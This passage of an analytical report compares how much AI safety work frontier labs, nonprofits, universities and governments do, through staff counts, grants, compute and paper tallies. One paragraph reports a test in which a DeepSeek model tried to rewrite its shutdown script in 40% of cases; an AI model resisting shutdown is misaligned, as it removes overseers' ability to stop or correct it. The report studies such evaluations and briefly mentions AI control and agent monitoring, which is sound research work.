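# Do Frontier AI Labs Do More Safety Work Than Others, and How Can One Tell?

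## The claim, the organisations compared and the questions inside it

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI safety work is research, testing, safeguards or governance meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Many people who follow the field believe these three companies do more safety work than smaller developers, universities, nonprofits and government institutes.

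The companies describe themselves in ways that encourage the belief that they do more safety work than others. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes their founding statements, in which Google DeepMind says it wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and OpenAI's charter declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. These statements don't show how much safety work the companies do. A researcher who had just accepted a job on a lab's safety team made a more substantive claim in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, writing that much of the labs' empirical technical safety work "is the best in the world". That claim is about the quality of experimental research and leaves out theory and policy, and the same essay lists important safety work done outside the labs.

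### What the claim could mean

Someone who says that frontier labs "do more for safety" could have any of five questions in mind, and the answers may well differ.

1. Who does the most safety work in total? Size helps a lot here. Suppose a company employs 4,000 people, 200 of them on safety, and a nonprofit employs 30 people who do nothing else. The company almost certainly does more.
2. Who gives safety the largest share of their own effort? Now the nonprofit wins, by 100% to 5%. The bar for a company is low, though. Safety makes up only about 2% of all AI research, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, so a developer can beat the average for AI research with a share that looks small.
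3. Whose work do other people use? Credit gets awkward when an idea starts in one place and grows up in another. AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of a model that might be trying to cause harm, came from the nonprofit Redwood Research, and labs took it up later.
4. Who follows the best practice when building and releasing models? A developer could in principle do well here by carefully applying other people's research, without publishing any of its own.
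5. Who leaves the world safer on balance? Frontier labs also make AI more capable, which may add to the danger that their safety teams are trying to reduce. One reader made the point in a discussion of *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a 2024 study of lab papers: companies could produce far more safety research than everyone else and still come out behind, if they push capabilities forward by even more.

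People often present evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another. For instance, a long list of safety papers is evidence about the total amount of safety work, but it is hardly any evidence about whether a company tested its latest model properly before release.

### Who does safety work

The oldest organisations in the field are nonprofits and university institutes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a census of safety organisations, begins with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 that worked on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI followed in 2016, as did several professors' research groups. The first two institutes stopped technical research in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since turned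 to advocacy.

The commercial labs developed alongside them. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in the mid-2010s, and both built their own safety teams. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, the year Redwood Research also started. A company's founding year is a poor guide to when its safety work began, and the census doesn't date the teams separately, so it can't show which organisations began safety work first.

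The number of organisations rose quickly after 2020. METR (short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and Apollo Research, third-party evaluators that test other organisations' models, both appear in the census from 2023. Governments entered in the same year, when Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute and the United States set up what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European AI Office followed in 2024. Safety has also become a business. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and Gray Swan, which sells security, both date from 2024.

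Universities still work on AI safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But no department has the hardware or money to train a frontier model, which in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

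The developers outside the leading group include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, and many Chinese firms, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). They differ a good deal. The expert panel for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute, saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It judged Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products.

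These groups overlap more than one would expect from their labels. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers using a list of organisations that includes Anthropic, Google Research and Meta as well as METR, the Berkeley centre and the British institute. Anyone comparing the labs with the safety field therefore has to exclude the labs from the field first.

### What counts as safety work

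Alignment training means training a model to behave as people intend. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This also makes the product more pleasant to use, so it is hard to say how much of the cost counts as safety spending.

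Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They might record its internal activity while it processes true and false statements, then fit a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, it could become part of a lie detector. It is much harder to tell whether it would still work on a model that was trying to deceive.

In dangerous-capability testing, evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or could escape human control. They also test whether models misbehave when given the chance. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, reported such a test of a DeepSeek model. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases, and in 12% when the provider's filters were running, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source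 AI* (2026). The difference matters because DeepSeek releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the filters.

Safeguards against misuse limit what users can get from a model whose abilities are already dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

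Governance covers the rules and institutions around AI safety work. For example, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) cites sources who said the three companies have been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. Such a body could raise standards across the industry, but it could also let the three companies write the rules by which others judge them.

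Published research is spread very unevenly across these kinds of work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability accounts for 34.9% of them, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for 19.3% and alignment training for 18.2%. Dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, AI control and research on deceptive models together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Developers and evaluators tend to report capability tests in their own documents, so a count of academic papers will miss most of these tests.

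How broadly to define safety is also unsettled. *Whose Safety?* puts 4,226 papers on AI ethics in a separate category. Much of this work concerns harm to people from systems already in use, and a broader definition of safety would include many of the papers. In 2026, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark that covers data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements by a model), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Many Western safety researchers would call those ordinary product flaws. An assessor who counts only catastrophic risks will rank organisations differently from one who counts every harm.

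### Safety frameworks and system cards

Much of the evidence about developers comes from two documents that they write about themselves.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023. The first three came from the leading labs: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover the risk of a model helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to adopt such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six signatories with no framework at the end of 2025,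 including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu.

The usual design ties a capability threshold to a set of precautions. Anthropic has set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that does AI research on its own. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger security and tighter controls on its use.

DeepSeek chose a different design in the framework it released on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets out its three tiers:

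- L1 models are weaker, in the relevant domain, than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek may release their weights once they pass a safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat that open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. They need further risk analysis and mitigation, and an ethics committee has to approve the release of their weights.
- L3 models are at the frontier or beyond it. The committee must approve these too, and DeepSeek may release the weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

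The tiers depend on what other companies have already released, so an ability that would put a model in L3 today could put it in L1, with a lighter review, once competitors publish stronger open models. Anthropic's thresholds are based on the ability itself, so they don't change when competitors release new models, though the company can still rewrite them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them numbered 3.0 or higher. Anyone checking a lab against its framework needs to know which version applied at the time.

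A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It also records how the developer applied its safety framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with the evaluations that the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for. Anthropic argues there partly by comparison, saying that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports on honesty, users' wellbeing, the model's capacity for sabotage and whether it can tell that it is being tested. The card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

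Many developers publish far less. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those results were available by launch day. The companies may have run other tests in private, but outsiders cannot give credit for tests they cannot see. The 857 releases also presumably include many minor variants for which nobody would expect a full card.

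### Reputation and the choice of comparison group

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) includes a ranking of AI companies by how much, according to Finke, the AI safety community thinks each devotes to making AI go well. Anthropic comes first. DeepMind, OpenAI and the American startup Thinking Machines share second place, followed by Mistral, Meta and xAI, with Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba at the bottom. Finke cites no survey, so it is probably best to treat the ranking as the opinion of his own circle.

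The Future of Life Institute's panel also had Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as its top three in July 2026, but it placed Mistral last of nine developers, behind the Chinese companies that Finke's contacts rank below it. The two rankings do not strictly contradict each other, since Finke's contacts ranked resources and the panel mostly ranked practice. Finke's own count of company publications also made him doubt the companies' reputations, particularly Anthropic's.

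Both lists contain only developers, so they leave out the British institute, the Berkeley centre and METR. They can support the claim that the leading labs do more safety work than other developers, but they can't be used to judge whether the labs do more than everyone else in the field. On that wider claim, opinion among people who know the research is much less favourable to the labs. One reader of the 2024 study of lab papers took its total of about 90 as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the top labs, and guessed that outsiders might have written more than that on unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model) alone. Another thought that outside research looked competitive in total, though neither had done a count.

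"Everyone else" is also ambiguous. Anthropic could easily do more safety research than any single university but less than all universities combined. The first comparison could appear in a press release and the second in a critic's reply, and both would be accurate.

### The order in which to take the measures

An assessor should settle which organisations to compare and what counts as safety work before collecting numbers, because a change in either can reverse the result. The first numbers to collect are staff, money and computing power, which show the scale of each organisation and are needed to work out the share that goes to safety. Papers and citations come next, because they show what each organisation's published work consists of and who used it. The assessor can then ask what labs can do with their private models and computing power that outsiders can't, because a lab with better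 access ought to produce more.

Scorecards should come only at this point, because they combine many judgements into one grade, and a reader who knows the underlying facts can see which judgements most affect the grade. Promises come next, because a good part of any grade for practice depends on what a company has said it will do, and readers can check the record to see whether it did. Net effect comes last because it draws on everything before it and also requires an estimate, which can't be directly checked, of what would have happened if the lab had never existed.

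## Counting people, money and computing power

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety staff, so anyone who wants to know the number has to estimate it. This involves listing the organisations, deciding which jobs qualify, estimating how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each organisation has in those jobs, and checking the estimates against what the organisations say about themselves. Two people who each spend half their working week on safety make one FTE.

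### The 2025 field count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 organisations that do technical safety work, with 629 FTEs between them. Three have closed, which leaves 67 organisations with 604 FTEs. (The total printed under the table is 645, but the rows don't add up to that.) Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, the same number as one professor's research group at Cambridge.

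The three leading labs therefore have 85 of the 604, or 14%. A second list, covering policy, governance and advocacy, totals about 500 FTEs. It gives Google DeepMind and OpenAI 10 each and has no entry for Anthropic, so combining the two lists would lower the labs' share to about 10%.

These figures are less certain than they look. The author checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they call "an intuitive guess". For the labs, they based the estimates partly on research agendas and output, and counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. That excludes an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards, whom a strict FTE count would include as 0.4. An early version also listed the nonprofit Apart Research twice by mistake, once with 10 people and once with 40. After a reader noticed, the two entries became one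 of 30, which cut the total by 20, more than the whole figure for OpenAI.

Several readers thought the labs' figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised by the numbers for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The author agreed the figures might be too low, since the labs had grown quickly and many of their staff may work on safety only some of the time.

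The readers are probably right, but the labs aren't the only organisations with a low figure. The AI Security Institute says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, twice the census figure, though some may have left and some may not be safety researchers. Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen since an earlier version of the census, and suggested that the whole count might be 50% to 100% too low. Correcting the undercount would raise the labs' share only if the census missed a larger proportion of people at the labs than elsewhere.

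### Olson's tally of the labs

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave a much higher number for the labs, calling it "a rough estimate", in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson argues that the companies' investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside what they spend on making models more powerful. The figures here come from a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. According to Mentat, about 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat puts OpenAI at roughly 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

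If Olson's count of 373 replaces the census's 85, the labs' share of technical safety staff rises from 14% to about 42%. The table also shows how the share changes if the census missed many people outside the labs.

| Assumption | Lab staff | Everyone else | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census figures throughout | 85 | 519 | 14% |
| Olson for the labs, census for everyone else | 373 | 519 | 42% |
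| Olson for the labs, everyone else raised by half | 373 | 779 | 32% |
| Olson for the labs, everyone else doubled | 373 | 1,038 | 26% |

The labs have less than half of the staff in every row, even though the last three rows probably use a broader definition of safety work for the labs than for anyone else. So most people who work on technical AI safety probably work somewhere other than a leading lab. It is much less clear who the biggest single employer is. The AI Security Institute comes first in the census, but OpenAI would be well ahead if it really has 200 safety staff.

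Timing explains little of the gap between 85 and 373. The two counts are about six months apart. At the census's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, the labs' 85 would have grown by about nine people in that time. Even if the labs' teams had grown by half, they would have reached only about 130.

Most of the difference must come from what each count includes, and 185 of the 288 extra people are at OpenAI. As Mentat points out, alignment research, red-teaming, policy and "trust and safety" (dealing with abuse of a product by its users) are different jobs, and the tally doesn't define "safety". A count that includes all of them could easily reach 200 at a company with hundreds of millions of users. But 15 is surely too low, because OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a list of eight teams and projects in technical safety research, which would mean about two people for each.

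### Total staff and share of staff

Olson's 3.4% is a safety share. A specialist such as Redwood Research will have a higher share than any large company, though it has only about 10 people in the census.

The share of staff who work on safety also depends on how many people a lab employs outside research. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles in early March 2026, according to *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI. Google DeepMind needs few sales staff because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its models. If the two labs had identical research departments, Google DeepMind would probably still have a higher share of safety staff.

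Growth causes a similar problem. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff among 5,000 employees, a share of 4%. If it doubles to 10,000 employees and its safety staff grows to 300, it has 50% more safety staff, but their share has fallen to 3%. This could well happen at OpenAI, which, according to Mentat, was planning to nearly double its headcount in 2026.

It would be fairer to compare safety researchers with all researchers rather than with all employees. If 20% of a company's employees do research and 3.4% do safety research, then about one researcher in six works on safety. Outsiders can't make that comparison for the leading labs because the labs have so far not published the necessary staff figures.

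### What the labs disclose, and what job postings add

The Future of Life Institute asked for these figures in the survey for its 2026 index. It asked each company to name its technical safety research teams, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give an approximate number of full-time-equivalent staff, counting each person once.

Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+". Those people work on blocking misuse and filtering content, which Z.ai describes as immediate product safety, so the 2025 census would probably have left them out. OpenAI named two leaders and listed its teams and projects. Anthropic cited its work on alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards "and more". Meta named teams without giving their size.

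Labs may have decent reasons for keeping quiet, such as not wanting to help rivals recruit. But a company that wants credit for the size of its safety effort could settle much of the argument by publishing one number and defining what it counts.

Hiring pages partly solve the problem because they are public. Denain and Hutcheson found that research of all kinds made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, so it must have had about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research.

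These figures show where the companies wanted to grow in March 2026, not how many people already worked in each area. A team with 20 openings might be large and expanding, or it might not exist yet, and a single listing can lead to one hire, ten or none. The published shares also don't separate safety research from other research. An assessor could separate them by reading the listings, and doing so every few months would show whether safety hiring was keeping up with other hiring. Even then, some safety jobs would be listed under engineering or policy rather than research.

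### Safety work under other names

A list of safety organisations also misses people who do relevant work elsewhere, many of them in universities, without calling it safety. In 2020, when the field was much smaller, Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much they contributed.

Leech started from a rough figure of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and asked what fraction of their work would help with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The model needs four guesses:

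- C, the fraction of AI work that goes into making systems more capable
- S, the fraction that goes into making present systems safe
- CS, the fraction of capability work that also helps to make present systems safe
- SL, the fraction of work on present safety that also helps with the long-term problem

The relevant fraction of all academic AI work is then (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL). Leech multiplied this by the number of academics and applied an 80% discount, reasoning that work aimed at something else is worth much less than work aimed at the problem.

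With invented inputs of 90% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant fraction is 0.65%. For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 585 people, or 117 after the discount. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, since late 2018, and knew that 37 of them worked on it full time. With these inputs, academics who had never thought of themselves as safety researchers would have matched the specialists.

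Leech concluded, roughly, that academia contributed at least on the same order as the people who worked on AI safety deliberately. He was confident that academia's contribution was notable but had little confidence in any particular estimate. That group of people also included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, so the comparison was between deliberate and incidental safety work and can't be used to rank labs against universities.

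The main reply was that the discount was far too small. One reader argued that alignment probably needs very focused attention and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. That reader guessed that the specialists did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Another thought the discount might be as little as 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. In the worked example, a 98% discount cuts the academics' contribution from 117 people to 12, which puts the specialists well ahead again. Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better and said the model used headcount because it was relatively easy to get.

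Nobody has a good way to measure that discount, and the same difficulty comes up inside the labs. Someone who stops a chatbot from insulting customers is doing safety work under a broad definition, but may not be helping with the risks that worry most safety researchers. Anyone who discounts incidental work at universities should also discount it at OpenAI.

### Grants and budgets

Labs spend money on safety through their own staff and computing, and through outside grants. The internal spending is almost certainly larger, but outsiders can only guess at it. If each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost $1 million a year in pay, equipment and overheads (a round number chosen for illustration), the four companies would be spending about $370 million a year. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

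The grants are easier to find, and most of them are small by comparison:

- OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, that was about £5.6 million of a total above £27 million, and OpenAI has no influence over which projects receive the money.
- Google DeepMind has a safety research fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute took this from a third party's list of grants, so the figure needs confirmation from Google.
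- Google DeepMind is also one of several partners in a fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes.
- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023 together with several philanthropies. It had over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

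Shared funds make it easy to give the labs too much credit. The AI Security Institute lists government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia among the backers of The Alignment Project, along with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and various philanthropies. Each can truthfully say it supports a £27 million fund. But the labs' total would be about $43 million even if they got credit for all of the multi-agent fund and the AI Safety Fund (about $10 million each), OpenAI's part of The Alignment Project, and a full $15 million from Google DeepMind's fund.

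Philanthropies give far more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated table of funders, has more recent figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
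| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

The 2026 column is a forecast, and the compilers warn that some money may appear in more than one row, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to an organisation called Resolution, was $160 million, according to *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. That is more than twenty times OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project and more than four times the entire fund. The fund is worth about $36 million and is the nearest thing here to a government grant budget.

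An assessor also has to avoid counting the same money as both the funder's spending and the recipient's income. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving among the main supporters. Adding FAR.AI's income to Coefficient Giving's spending would count Coefficient Giving's contribution twice.

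The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, could change how much money goes to AI safety. In 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, as part of an eventual $25 billion. OpenAI cited both sums when the Future of Life Institute asked whether it had a plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable. Only a fraction of the money is for AI safety, because the $25 billion covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", and the $1 billion is spread over several programmes.

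The resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants when its head, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, described it in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He names four areas of work: protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the four received equal amounts, model safety would get about $33 million. A broader definition of safety would also include the money for pandemics and cybersecurity, since AI could make engineered pandemics and cyberattacks worse.

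If the bulletin's forecast of $250 million is right, the foundation will go from nothing to about 15% of what these four funders give in 2026. That would make it a major funder of safety work outside the labs, though still well behind Coefficient Giving. Whether OpenAI the company should get credit for this money is a separate question, so someone comparing companies might reasonably list the foundation on its own line.

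### Computing power

Computing power may matter more than staff or grants because it limits which experiments a researcher can run. Testing whether a training method makes large models deceptive requires training large models, probably several times with small changes. Ten people can do that if they have enough chips, but a larger staff can't make up for a lack of them. OpenAI similarly says that independent researchers often find it difficult to do alignment work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing. It also concedes that labs have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research, including theoretical work.

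Labs are also starting to use computing power for work that people used to do. OpenAI's list for the Future of Life Institute includes a project on automating alignment research, and Anthropic says in its safety framework that it expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. If a lab runs a thousand copies of a model on a safety problem overnight, a headcount won't include any of that work.

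Labs offer outsiders some computing power, but the standard amounts are tiny. Anthropic's programme for external researchers usually provides $1,000 in credit for using its models, and OpenAI's provides up to $1,000. That pays for a fair number of questions to a finished model but covers little of the cost of training one.

Computing power is important, but it is the resource outsiders know least about. Even the Future of Life Institute's question about safety teams asked for their names, missions and staff, but not their chips. The best-known figure is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of the computing power it had secured to work on controlling superintelligent AI, but a pledge doesn't show how much a team actually used.

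A lab that did publish a figure would need to explain what it included. OpenAI, for instance, monitors its internal coding agents with one of its most capable models, running at maximum reasoning effort. That is safety work and could use a great deal of computing, but it isn't research. The filters that check users' requests aren't research either, and they use more computing as the number of customers grows, so a single combined figure could rise just because the lab's sales did. A useful disclosure would give separate chip-hours for research experiments, tests before release and safeguards in daily use, along with the lab's total for the same period.

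## Counting papers and measuring their influence

Labs keep most of their figures on staff and computing power private, but papers are public and carry their authors' names, so anyone can count them. The counts still differ widely. The three leading labs have 90% of the safety papers on one recent list, while their staff appear on only about 10% of those in another count. Most of the gap comes from decisions the counters made before they started, and neither figure is a mistake.

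Anyone counting safety papers first needs a pool of papers, which could be everything that certain conferences accepted, everything on the labs' websites, or a hand-picked list of important work. They then have to define safety clearly enough to decide, for example, whether a paper on chatbots' false statements belongs. They also have to decide who gets credit for joint work, and whether to add up papers or citations. Calculating safety's share of research also requires a total to divide by, which is the hardest figure to get.

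### Who gets credit for a shared paper

An attribution rule decides which organisation gets credit when people from several of them write a paper together. Suppose a paper has ten authors, six at Berkeley, three at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. The lead author is a Berkeley student who did the work as a fellow at MATS, the mentoring programme, with one of the DeepMind authors as mentor. The paper thanks MATS in its acknowledgements, but nobody lists it as an employer. Three common rules would divide the credit like this:

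| Rule | MATS | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead organisation, with fellowships counted as hosts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any affiliation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of authors | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Under the any-affiliation rule, a paper with ten authors from three organisations is counted three times, so adding up the organisations' totals overstates the number of papers. The fractional rule avoids this, but it treats all ten authors as equal contributors, and the seventh author of a machine-learning paper may have done very little.

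None of the rules handles mentoring well, and the leading labs do a fair amount of it. According to the Future of Life Institute, staff at all three mentor MATS fellows, and Anthropic also runs its own programme, which funds and mentors fellows for four months. The institute found no formal mentoring programme for outside safety researchers at the other six developers it graded. If a lab researcher meets a fellow every week and reshapes the whole project, the lab gets no credit for the resulting paper under the lead-organisation rule. Under the any-affiliation rule, it gets as much credit as it would for a paper its own staff wrote alone, even if a philanthropy paid the fellow's stipend.

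### Safety papers at the main conferences

A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model assigned it to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

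The project then searched the safety papers for a list of known safety organisations, programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. MATS was the lead organisation on the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. Google DeepMind had an affiliation, lead or otherwise, on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

The lead-organisation ranking is somewhat unfair to the labs. The classifier counted a company as the lead only if its own authors led the paper, but it applied a looser standard to other organisations and listed Mila as the lead on some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. Even so, the gap between 42 and 107 suggests that Google DeepMind's researchers often contribute to work that others lead.

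The three labs' any-affiliation counts add up to 232, or 10% of the safety papers. Some of those papers probably have authors from two labs and so are counted twice. The number of distinct papers could be as low as 107 if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a DeepMind author, but that is very unlikely. The search will also have missed some affiliations, because it covered only the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements. The true share could be a little above or below 10%, but it could be near half only if the search missed a very large number of affiliations.

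Most of the other papers don't come from well-known safety nonprofits either. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the list. That share fell from five of the nine papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 that the project could retrieve, or 16%, in 2026. The established safety organisations publish more every year, but researchers outside them account for most of the field's growth. Comparing the labs only with organisations such as MATS and METR therefore leaves out most of the people who write safety papers for these conferences.

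Funders hardly appear in most rankings, though they arguably deserve some credit. Coefficient Giving appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, more than the number with any author affiliated with Google DeepMind. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in 10. Funding research is a different kind of contribution from running experiments, but some of those experiments might not have happened without the grants.

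Counts of conference papers also miss a lot of safety work, including preprints, reports and blog posts. They may understate labs' work more than universities', because academics' careers depend on accepted papers, while lab researchers can publish results on the company website. Anthropic and OpenAI staff mentor MATS fellows on both AI control and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem), but the classification found only nine conference papers on AI control and five on model organisms.

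### A list on which the labs have 90%

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes a count of technical safety papers by nine developers. Zach Stein-Perlman built the original list for AI Lab Watch, a project that assessed companies' safety practices. The list ran to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added five companies.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
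|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have none. The three leading labs therefore have 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%.

This is good evidence that the leading labs publish more research on extreme risks than other developers do. Like the index's ranking, though, it covers only developers. The same three labs' share changes a great deal with the pool:

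| Pool of safety papers | Papers in the pool | Leading labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Nine developers' papers on the index's list | 127 | 90% |
| Conference papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder | about 600 | 39% |
| All conference safety papers | 2,328 | 10% |

The two lower rows use the total of 232, which still includes the double counting. The periods also differ, because the conference papers go back to 2019.

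The definitions also differ, as is clear from each lab's counts. Anthropic has 46 papers on the index's list and 51 in the conference count, but Google DeepMind has 40 and 107, and OpenAI has 28 and 74. The list includes only work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from models that don't behave as intended. It covers research published anywhere, including code and data, but leaves out papers on hallucinations. Anthropic comes first on this list and last of the three at the conferences, perhaps because it publishes more of its safety work on its own sites. An assessor who favored Anthropic or Google DeepMind could choose the count that ranks that lab first.

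A company with no papers on the list may still do safety work. It could employ people to build filters against misuse, as Z.ai does. The institute's staff also had to search for the added companies' work themselves, and they may have missed some, particularly in Chinese. But xAI and Mistral publish in English, and poor searching alone can't easily explain four zeros out of nine.

### Citations

Citations are better evidence than paper counts of whose work other people use. The most detailed comparison is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington).

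Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It had nothing by Anthropic, so the team also collected papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and used data from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 study of lab papers. The team then used a keyword search, followed by a language model, to pick out 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability". This category includes bias, privacy and performance testing, so the total isn't comparable with the conference count, in which ethics and reliability were separate classes.

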